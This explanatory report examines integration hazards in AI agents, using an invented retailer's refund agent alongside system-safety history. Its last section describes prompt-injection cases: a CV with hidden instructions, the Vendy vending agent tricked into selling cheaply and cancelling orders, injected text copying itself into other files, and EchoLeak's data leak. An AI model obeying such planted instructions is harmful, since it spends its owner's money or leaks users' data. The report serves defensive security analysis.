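# Integration hazards in AI systems that neither the model provider nor the deployer registers

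## The parties, the parts and the hazard registers

An integration hazard is a hazard that exists only when an AI model works in combination with other parts, permissions or users, and removing one of them eliminates it. The other parts are often ordinary, such as a mailbox, a folder of company documents, a payment system or an outside web service, and different companies tend to supply them. Each company may check its own part for hazards and record what it finds, while nobody checks the combination.

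Safety engineers developed hazard registers before AI existed, for equipment that many firms build together. The registers' vocabulary applies to AI systems with little change.

### Hazards and the hazard log

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions allow. If a shop's freezer leaks water across an aisle, the wet floor is the hazard, the leak is its cause, and a customer's broken wrist would be the harm. A control removes the hazard or makes the harm less likely or less serious. In the wet-floor example in *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from the British safety body IOSH, blocking off the floor lowers the likelihood that someone slips, and cleaning up the spill removes the hazard. In the guide, risk is that likelihood combined with how serious the harm could be.

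The barrier and the mop don't fix the freezer. If the shop leases it, the manager may have to wait for the leasing company's engineer, and until then the water will come back. One hazard can therefore need controls from two organisations, and somebody has to keep track of both sets of controls.

A hazard log does that job. It is the maintained record of known hazards, their causes, the controls on them and the person responsible for each control. Some industries call it a risk register, and "register" is the general word. One entry for the shop might look like this:

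| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Water on the floor of the frozen-food aisle |
| Cause | Leaking freezer drain |
| Severity and likelihood | Serious (a fall could break a bone); likely while the aisle stays open |
| Controls | (a) Barrier and mopping; (b) repair of the drain |
| Owner | (a) Shop manager; (b) leasing company |
| Status | Open: engineer has not confirmed the repair |

Real logs hold more than this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military equipment projects, adds a unique reference for each hazard, the sequence of events that would turn it into an accident, and links to the full analysis. Staff enter conceivable accidents as well as those that have happened. They update the log when the design, an operating procedure or the surroundings change.

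The owner field needs some care because owning a hazard is a larger duty than owning a control. The Ministry assigns owners to controls, since one hazard usually has several controls of different kinds. The main contractor might own a design change, the training authority a topic in the maintainers' course, and the user an operating procedure. Only the person with overall authority answers for the whole hazard. The hazard's owner keeps it on a register, makes sure someone controls it, and answers for it if the control fails.

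A companion page, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, recommends that an entry's status stay "open" until staff have confirmed every control. This can take a long time when the control is a procedure that will be written much later in the project. Staff should close entries with a reason, such as "out of scope" or "not considered credible", rather than delete them. A hazard that one team has closed as out of scope may still exist, and it may be in another team's scope or outside every team's scope.

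### From a model to an agent

An invented online retailer of household goods uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service email. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up company documents, tracks parcels through an outside delivery service, and can issue refunds of up to £200. A member of staff handles larger refunds. The example is ordinary, since handling customer queries and processing refunds are the first two uses listed in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance for businesses from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

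The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of examples to take in text and produce text. The model can open a mailbox or move money only through the other parts of the agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Besides the model, the list includes instructions in ordinary language, memory, planning, tools, and the protocols through which agents communicate with tools and with one another. It also includes two safety measures, controls such as access limits and human approvals, and logging so that people can later trace what the agent did.

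Engineers call the software around the model its scaffolding. It gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and a loop in which to act. Much of what people experience as the AI's behaviour depends on this software and its settings.

Retrieval means fetching documents or records while the system runs and placing them in the model's input. The retailer's model was not trained on the company's returns policy, so when a customer asks about a return, software searches the company's files for the relevant page and inserts what it finds next to the customer's question. The model uses the inserted text even if it is out of date.

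A tool lets the system do something outside the model, such as query a database or make a payment. The model produces a structured request that names the tool and the values to pass to it, such as a tracking number. The scaffolding makes the call with credentials that someone has given it and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Permissions determine which records the credentials open, whether the agent may change them or only read them, and how much money it may send.

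IMDA says there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that most agents can plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. A workable definition is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

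Suppose a customer emails the retailer to say that a £60 kettle never arrived. The scaffolding places the email in the model's input, below the standing instructions. The model requests the order record, and retrieval supplies it along with the page of the returns policy on lost parcels. The model then requests the parcel's status, and the scaffolding sends the tracking number to the delivery company's service and gets back a line of text. If that line and the policy together indicate that the parcel is lost, the model requests a £60 refund. The retailer's payment system checks that the amount is no more than £200 and pays it. The model then drafts a reply, and the scaffolding sends it. The model has run four times, and no employee has looked at the case.

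The retailer would not consider that reckless. One of the usual levels of human involvement that IMDA describes requires the agent to get approval only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

### Who supplies, configures and pays for what

Four companies are involved in the exchange about the kettle. The model provider trained the model and supplies it to others. The integrator built a product around the model, in this case a customer-service agent that it sells to many shops. (EU law usually calls the integrator the provider of the AI system.) The tool supplier, here the delivery company, runs an outside service, connector or data source that the system calls. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product under its own authority, with its own data and users. The users are the customers who write in and the service staff who take over the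 larger refunds.

| Party | Supplies | Configures | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, which the integrator's software reaches over the internet | The model's training and general safeguards | The integrator, by volume of use |
| Integrator | The agent product: scaffolding, retrieval software, connectors | Standing instructions, the loop, the choice of model | The retailer, by monthly subscription |
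| Tool supplier (delivery company) | Parcel tracking | The wording of status messages; which parcels the retailer's credentials can open | The retailer, as part of its delivery contract |
| Deployer (retailer) | Mailbox, company documents, order records, payment system | Which files the agent may search, the £200 limit, when staff step in | Its customers, when they buy goods |
| Users | Emails; decisions on larger refunds | Nothing | Customers: nobody. Staff: the retailer |

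The retailer has no contract with the model provider, and the integrator has no contract with the delivery company, whose service the integrator's connector calls every few minutes.

One company may hold several of these roles. The retailer is also a tool supplier, because it runs the payment system that the agent uses. If it had built the agent itself, it would be the integrator too. The boundaries between roles can also change. In January 2026 IMDA grouped companies that offer a platform for building agents with companies that sell finished agents, but its May revision separated them. IMDA's "model developer", "system provider" and "tooling provider" correspond to the model provider, integrator and tool supplier in this report.

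The number of roles a company holds affects what its staff can examine. Dayos, a business-software firm whose case appears in the IMDA framework, built an agent on its own platform to handle internal IT requests. Before launch, its staff scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. They let the agent reset passwords alone, required an engineer's sign-off when it diagnosed failed connections between systems, and left changes to security settings to people. Dayos had built the agent and would also suffer the consequences of its mistakes, so it could change either the product or its own use of it.

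Even within a single firm, different people hold different duties. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, built an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. One team designs and monitors the system, another advises on risk and controls, specialists review each draft, and a named "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use. PwC could name that person by internal decision because everyone involved was in the same firm. The invented retailer would have to negotiate a similar arrangement with three suppliers, one of which it has no dealings with. It would also know less about what it was running, because IMDA warns that agents from outside parties can be difficult to observe and control. A buyer may struggle to learn what information such an agent relies on, or how it stores and uses data.

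### A hazard between the parts

Suppose the delivery company introduces a new status message, "not delivered: closed", for parcels that its drivers bring back to the depot overnight because a road was shut. A person could phone the depot and learn that the parcel will come the next day, but the agent has only the message. The model treats the parcel as lost, the returns policy allows refunds for lost parcels, and the payment system pays any amount up to £200, so the retailer begins to refund goods that arrive the next morning.

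No part is broken. The message is true, the policy is sensible and the payment system enforces its limit. The model's reading is mistaken, but a new employee might make the same mistake. If the agent did not have permission to pay refunds, the worst outcome would be a confusing email.

It is hard to say in advance which company would have registered this hazard. The delivery company issues no refunds on the retailer's sales, so it has little reason to list wrong ones. The model provider has probably never seen the status messages. The integrator sells the same product to shops with different couriers and refund limits. The retailer is the most likely of the four to have registered it, and a careful one might have an entry for "agent issues wrong refund", with the £200 limit as the control. That limit caps each payment but does not address the cause, which is another company's wording, and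 the retailer may not hear that the wording has changed.

The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that, under consumer law, they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. A customer wrongly refused a refund by the agent therefore knows to pursue the retailer. But the retailer's responsibility for the result does not make anyone there aware of the new status message.

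Older industries have procedures for hazards that cross boundaries of responsibility. When a project under the UK Ministry of Defence finds a hazard that is another project's responsibility, staff must pass the information to the person with authority there and record the handover in their own log. The Ministry also wants a single log that all parties with a genuine need can read, and custody of it may move from the main contractor to the Ministry's own team once the equipment is in service. In England's health service, the manufacturer and the user organisation each assess the product, according to NHS England. All these arrangements depend on someone noticing the hazard. The handover also requires a known person to receive the information, which a ministry that commissions the whole system can arrange far more easily than a shop with a software subscription.

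The nearest published description of this problem in AI is Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Quebec institute Mila. It considers a harder case, in which agents from different companies act on one another. Different actors may be responsible for the model, the application and its operation, no single provider sees how its system interacts with the others, and no single report covers the interactions. The argument applies only partly to the retailer, which has one agent and a handful of tools and can at least read its own payment records. But knowledge is divided in much the same way. All four companies could keep careful registers and still omit the closed road, or the retailer could list it without anyone being assigned to deal with the wording. It remains open who is in a position to find such a hazard and who should own it.

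## What counts as an integration hazard

In the case of the closed road, the wrong refunds stop if the agent loses either its permission to pay refunds or its access to the delivery company's messages. Neither change alters the model, the returns policy or the payment system.

A hazard is an integration hazard if it would disappear when one part, permission or group of users was removed and everything else stayed the same. The removal can be hypothetical. The retailer bought the agent partly to pay refunds, so it may prefer to keep that permission and ask the delivery company for a clearer message.

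In *System Safety*, a 2009 lecture at MIT, Nancy Leveson used an example from aviation. An air traffic controller keeps two aircraft apart by giving both crews coordinated instructions, and a cockpit device called TCAS can do the same. Neither is defective, and the aircraft are safe with either one alone. They are unsafe when both give instructions independently, because one crew might follow the controller while the other follows the device.

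Removing a part also ends the hazard when that part is simply broken, so it helps to ask what the part would do elsewhere. A payment system that ignores its £200 limit will overpay in any shop that uses it. The message "not delivered: closed" does no harm on a web page where customers track their own parcels. Four other kinds of problem are easy to confuse with integration hazards:

| Kind of problem | Example at the retailer | What sets it apart |
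|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The payment system pays £900 despite the £200 limit | The part breaks its own specification, and the hazard follows it to the next shop |
| Deliberate misuse by the user | A customer who has the kettle says that it never came | The user wants the harm and might try the same lie on a human clerk |
| Model defect | The model invents a safety rating for a kettle | The error remains without the mailbox, the tracking or the refunds, and turns up in other products |
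| Society-wide risk | Shops everywhere replace service staff with agents | The risk remains if this retailer gives up its agent |

Published lists of AI risks seldom list integration hazards separately. *We have no Science of safe AI*, a report from the European think tank CFG, cites an expert panel's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Most integration hazards would fall under malfunctions, which include using a model in the wrong environment. But that category also includes bias and loss of control over autonomous systems, so it is little help in deciding which company should look for which hazards.

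Misuse overlaps with integration hazards. Without the refund permission, the lying customer would get nothing, so the fraud would count as an integration hazard under the removal test alone. The two differ in the user's intent. Nobody in the closed-road case wants a wrong refund, so a retailer that looked only for dishonest customers would miss the hazard. A register could still list the refund permission as a cause of both cases.

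Model defects are hard to identify in practice because people rarely observe a model on its own. *AI as systems not just models*, a forum post, points out that the test scores developers publish for a model are scores for systems built around it. The reported score is roughly the highest that any system built on the model achieves. Safety researchers likewise search for the system that brings out a model's worst behaviour. A claim that a hazard lies "in the model" is therefore usually an inference from seeing the same error in several products.

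### Accidents in which nothing fails

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. System safety began in the 1950s with the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. They treated safety as a property of the whole system. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* divides accidents into two main types. In a component failure accident, one or more parts stop doing what they should. In a component interaction accident, the harm comes from how the parts affect one another, and every part may be meeting its requirements. The parts can be mechanical, digital, human or social.

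In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform the function its requirements define. Reliability is the probability that it meets those requirements for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

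Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) reconstructs the descent. The lander was to come down on a parachute and then on its engines. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs would detect the ground, and the software would then shut the engines down. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* explains that the software had to do this within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might overturn.

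The probable sequence was this:

1. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement made the sensors give a brief false signal of touchdown.
2. The software, which read the sensors 100 times a second, accepted any signal that lasted for two readings in a row. Ground tests showed that most of the false signals lasted long enough.
3. The software stored the false touchdown.
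4. At a height of 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown data, and the stored signal made it shut down the engines.
5. The lander, already descending at about 13 metres per second, fell the rest of the way and struck the ground at about 22. A normal landing speed was 2.4.

The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

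Under the removal test, the hazard clearly depended on both the legs and the software's control of the engines. On a lander with fixed legs, the same software would have had no false signal to store. If the software had not controlled the engines, the false signal would have been only a stray entry in a data file. Engineers expected the signal, so the legs were not faulty either.

It is less clear whether the software was faulty. Leveson writes that it performed correctly, as its requirements specified, while JPL's board writes that it should have ignored early signals and "was not properly implemented". Leveson's lecture suggests how both can be right. The requirements for the whole spacecraft barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but this rule never reached the separate software requirements document. The software therefore met its own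 requirements but broke the spacecraft's. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans required a check that brief false signals would do no harm.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts had identified the hazard. Their fault tree, a diagram that traces a possible loss back to its causes, included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, described the software's design and testing to them, and they had no concerns after hearing the description. In the terms of a hazard log, they accepted a control based on the description given by the supplier that had built it, and the control did not work.

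Few accidents are this clear-cut. Leveson also discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, which most people would call a failure. But a sister ship had once sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived safely. The *Herald* was moving fast in shallow water, and its open car deck had no dividers to stop the water from running to one side. The ship's designers, the harbour's designers and the people who set the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another.

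In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five space missions that went wrong, including the lander, and found that responsibility was divided among partners in ways that left gaps. In one, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999 because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. Several people each handled part of the process for producing such constants, and investigators could not identify anyone in charge of all of it. The wrong constant was an ordinary component fault, so divided responsibility can let through simple errors as well as harmful interactions. Leveson chose these cases because they all involved software, so they cannot show how common interaction accidents are, but they do show that competent organisations can overlook hazards between parts even within a single project.

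### Whether safety is a property of the model

Leveson concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, made a similar claim about AI. Their argument has two premises:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on its context, such as who asked for it, why, and what they do with it.
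2. The model lacks that context.

It follows that the model alone cannot settle whether a use is safe.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show it to the model. The developer therefore could not stop the model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether. Homework raises the same difficulty without a criminal, since a model asked to write an essay has no information about whether a teacher assigned it.

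If a developer builds safeguards against misuse into a model, the model will refuse innocent requests and help with some harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

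The essay makes an exception for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and says a model should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse. They think it also applies, though less strongly, to accidents and several other failures, and they say studying models makes sense when the worry is wrong legal or medical advice.

That limit matters here because the second premise changes when nobody is hiding anything. A phisher deliberately keeps the attachment from the model. At the retailer, the context is missing because the integrator, which writes the agent's standing instructions, doesn't know about the new message. One sentence in those instructions could explain that "closed" means a delayed parcel. So in an integrated product, the missing context can often be supplied, provided that somebody notices it is missing.

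Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, tries to supply missing context even for misuse. Wybitul accepts that the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. The proposed system would verify a user's credentials, such as a post at a research institute, classify the model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and release an answer only when the credentials meet the category's requirements. The proposal is conceptual, and credentials are more reliable evidence of a user's identity than of their intent.

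Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024). O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to put a safety measure in the model, while other measures belong in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing where to put a measure takes skill, and a blanket rule against either option is unhelpful.

This reply is consistent with both stated premises, since putting measures in the setting would make little sense if the setting did not matter. It contradicts the essay's unstated third premise: that a safeguard belongs in the model only if the model can tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a counterexample to that premise. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent among the outputs that are harmful in any context, then corrected the text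 after a reader pointed out that consent is itself context, which the model does not have. Yet they still consider it worthwhile for developers to make their models refuse all nude images, because users lose far less from that than they would if models refused all emails.

O'Keefe is right about this, and the point also applies to integration hazards. A model provider that has never heard of the delivery company could still train its model to ask a person before spending money based on an unclear message. This would make wrong refunds rarer at the retailer and many other shops, but it would also interrupt their staff more often. The removal test shows what a hazard depends on, but it does not show that the best control is in the part one imagines removing, or that the company supplying that part should pay for the control.

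Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that people keep treating safety as a property of the model because this would make accountability simple. A company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed. They add that a developer has little incentive to look for misuse it can't prevent, because finding it would mean admitting that it released a model it knows people can abuse. Developers may also have little incentive to look for integration hazards, though the essay contains no evidence on that.

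### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot on a retailer's website tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, when the limit is 30. If the model made up the figure, and makes up similar figures in other products, this is a model defect. If the figure came from an outdated policy page, the error is in the page, and any employee who relied on it would give the same wrong answer. But the figure may have come from a correct page about trade customers, which the retrieval software supplied for a question from a member of the public. In that case the page is correct, the model has repeated it accurately, and the false answer is an integration hazard. The customer sees the same answer in all three cases, so the retailer can classify the error only if it recorded the model's input.

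A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain forbidden instructions, the removal test suggests that this is not an integration hazard, because the same wording is likely to work in other products built on the same model. The user wants the result, so this is misuse that exploits a model defect. If the user jailbreaks the retailer's agent to get an undeserved refund, the loss also depends on the agent's permission to issue refunds. The retailer then has an integration hazard to record alongside the misuse, and a lower refund limit would reduce that hazard whatever the model provider does.

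Indirect prompt injection occurs when, for example, an agent processing email obeys a hostile instruction in a message from someone who is not using the product. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos groups jailbreaks and prompt injection together as attempts by outsiders to manipulate a model. This grouping is useful for defending the model, since both attacks exploit how it responds to text. The removal test separates them, because an agent that cannot read outside email will never receive the instruction, and one that cannot send data or money can do much less with it. The weakness is in the model, but most of the harm depends on what the integrator and the retailer have connected to it.

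Advice that is harmless to most adults but dangerous to a child is harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's chatbot how to clear a blocked sink, and it gives correct directions for using a strong drain cleaner that the shop sells. An adult can follow them safely, but a nine-year-old alone at home may not be able to. This meets the definition of an integration hazard because the hazard would disappear if no children used the chatbot, even though the model, the directions and the product stayed the same.

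Any hazard disappears if one removes everyone it could hurt, so the test must also require that the output be sound for the remaining users. The drain-cleaner directions meet that condition. A chatbot that wrongly calls a medicine safe in pregnancy does not, because that statement is false for every reader, even though it endangers only pregnant users.

Even with that limit, the definition gives no clear answer when a combination is almost universal. For example, children use many consumer products, and if the same advice endangers them in nearly all of those products, the hazard looks like a model defect. So does a hazard that involves tools the model provider supplies with its model. There is no agreed number of products at which a combination counts as part of the model.

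The test can also give a partial result. Cutting the refund limit from £200 to £20 reduces the closed-road hazard but doesn't end it, and removing the refund permission still leaves customers with a confusing email. The result depends on how the hazard is worded in the register. It passes the test as "agent pays for parcels that are not lost" but not as "agent misunderstands delivery messages".

The greatest uncertainty is about the model's specification. Leveson notes that where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. A metal rod for a car can come with a standard to meet, but a general-purpose language model comes with far less, and probably with nothing about parcel messages. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that a rod is equally safe with or without a standard,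 though using it without one would be foolish. Similarly, a missing specification does not change how often the agent pays a wrong refund, but it leaves the companies without an agreed way to say whether the model failed. The integrator can call the closed-road refund a model error and the model provider can call it a problem with the product, because neither has a document that would prove the other wrong.

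## Prompt injection through connected data

The retailer's agent reads every email that reaches the customer-service address, so any stranger can attempt an indirect prompt injection. Unlike the closed road, this hazard involves an attacker, and model providers test for it and publish the results.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The integrator's standing instructions, the returns policy and the customer's email all arrive in the same sequence. Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to the software-security project OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism gives these parts different levels of authority (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

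Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by keeping the command separate from what the user typed, so that the database never treats the user's entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV, the model treats it as an instruction, and the candidate gets an interview.

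Developers can train a model to prioritize its standing instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for known attacks. These remedies make an attack less likely to succeed, but none of them fully separates instructions from data. A mark around the customer's email is more text in the same sequence, and an attacker can keep rewording a blocked phrase. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer.

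### Three conditions and who supplies them

The software developer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Willison's concern is stolen data. The retailer could lose money as well, so its conditions are slightly wider:

| Condition | At the retailer | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
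| Text that outsiders can write | Customers' emails; delivery status messages | Anyone with an email address, and the delivery company; the integrator's connectors bring the text in |
| Access to something valuable | Order records, company documents, money for refunds | The retailer |
| A way to act or send data out | Email replies, refund requests | The integrator builds the tools; the retailer turns them on and sets the limits |

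The model provider is not in the table because it supplies the weakness but none of the three conditions. If the agent only drafted replies for staff to send, a hostile email could spoil a draft but could not move money by itself. If the agent took questions only from staff, customers could not reach it, but the delivery company's messages still could.

Meta's "rule of two", which Fogel quoted at the conference, is a rule of thumb based on the same idea. An agent should have no more than two of Willison's three properties in any session that does not require human approval. The retailer's agent had all three when it handled the missing kettle, and no employee looked at the case. To follow the rule, the retailer would have to put a person back into each such exchange, which it bought the agent partly to avoid.

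Fogel considers both ideas helpful but incomplete, because researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. Attacks on money may be the simplest example. OpenAI tested an agent called Vendy, which ran a vending machine in one of its offices. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an attacking model got Vendy to lower its prices, sell a product worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An agent doesn't need private data to be tricked into changing a price, as long as it reads an outsider's text and has the power to change prices.

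Untrusted text can also come from another agent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays a report from the security firm Adversa AI about tests that OpenAI ran in simulated environments. Some hostile texts made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the text into its email replies, files and Slack posts, where a second agent might read it. If the retailer let its agent add notes to the company documents, a stranger's email could end up in a file that the staff, and any other software that searches their files, treat as the company's own.

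### The published robustness figures

OpenAI reports results for both indirect injection and direct injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. Only the indirect results concern connected data, and they are usually worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct attacks. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The previous figure for indirect attacks was 96.23%, which matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Sol.

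OpenAI's cheaper models did less well on indirect attacks. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese financial news report, covers the models that OpenAI gave to ChatGPT users in October. It lists GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% on indirect attacks and 99.99% on direct ones, and GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, at 95.80% and 99.79%. 鲍 attributes the results to OpenAI's GPT-Red testing. The accompanying system card is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross gives the same indirect scores but credits them to a blog's analysis of that card, so they are less directly sourced than Astra's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, so none of these models is the company's newest.

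Because an attacker can try more than once, a score of 97.13% can still leave a high chance of a successful attack. If a model resists each hostile item with probability *p*, and the items are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* items succeeds is 1 − *p*ⁿ. For 50 items at 97.13%, that chance is about 77% (1 − 0.9713⁵⁰).

| Model | Indirect attacks resisted | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
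|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.80% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 10% |

On the same assumptions, an attacker would need about 24 items for an even chance of success against GPT-6 Sol and about 330 against Astra. The integrator usually chooses the model, and the retailer may not know which one its agent currently uses.

### Why a test rate is not a field rate

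The 77% is a calculation about a test, so the retailer cannot treat it as its own risk. TechRepublic gives the same caution about the GPT-5.6 results, which are the shares of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. Estimating the retailer's risk would also require knowing the number of attacks, and it might receive no hostile email for a year and then 500 in an afternoon.

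The success of prompt injection also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since superseded. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a system where the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

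Simon Willison describes a public challenge that used the same model, Opus 4.6, in which people emailed an agent to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent had standing instructions never to disclose credentials or run code in response to an email. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, although the volume of mail had led to the suspension of a Google account. The two results are compatible because the challengers were volunteers rather than a trained attacking model, but a company that knew only one of the results would badly misjudge the model.

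The figures for the graphical interface also conflict with the assumption that attempts are independent. If every attempt had a separate 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was still below 79% after 200. The attacks probably succeeded quickly on some of the test's tasks and hardly ever on others. At the retailer, fifty versions of one weak attack may therefore all fail, and an attack that works once may work on every later email.

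Test results also depend on which attacks are used. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT-Red, and the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red. OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way. Because a model may resist the attacker it trained against better than an unfamiliar one, OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that makes attack-testing tools, run 1,810 selected attacks on its models in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

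These results differ from what OpenAI's internal ones would predict. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's internal failure rate of 3.77% would imply a failure rate of about 44% after 15 attempts, well above Gray Swan's figure. Astra's internal rate of 0.21% would imply about 3%, well below Gray Swan's figure. Heavier training against GPT-Red could explain why the direction of the mismatch changed between models, but so could differences between the two sets of tasks. In both tests, Astra was much harder to attack than its predecessor.

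A new kind of attack can also make an old robustness score obsolete. According to The Hacker News (2026), an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1. Any robustness score for GPT-5.1 from before that discovery would not have covered the attack. The same class of attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

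The closest published test to the retailer's situation concerns "dots", agents that OpenAI launched in September. A dot runs continuously on Astra, with its own cloud computer, and handles email and other recurring work. In each of 100 trials, testers delivered 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks by GPT-Red. OpenAI counted no successes in these 16,600 attacks, or in a further 2,638 attempts in which GPT-Red kept refining an email in response to what the dot did. At Astra's general failure rate of 0.21%, the first test alone would have produced about 35 successes.

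The difference may come from the dots' confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. These emails may also have been easier to resist than the attacks in the general test. Either way, Astra was tested with that policy and those tools, so an integrator that connected it to a mailbox with its own instructions could not assume the same rate.

### Who made the repair

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, is the best-known case in a widely used product. Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. According to Cross, Copilot could in the background process an email containing hidden text and send out confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

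Microsoft fixed the flaw as the integrator, because it had built the route between the outsider's email and the customer's confidential data. The customer could have disconnected its documents, but it would have lost most of what it was paying for. A more resistant model would have made successful attacks rarer but left the route open.

In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a framework other companies use to build their own agents. Prompt injection could lead to unauthorised code execution because of how the framework connected the model's outputs to tools. Cross attributes the fault to the harness around the model rather than the model itself. The framework's maker usually has to correct the code for such flaws, and every integrator that used it then has to install the correction.

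Ownership is harder to settle when the user has authorised the connection or told the agent not to ask before acting. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case from July 2026 that raises this question, although it involves a false click rather than hostile text. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start one of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and so make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because the assistant did not check that a real person had clicked. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the reading happens silently.

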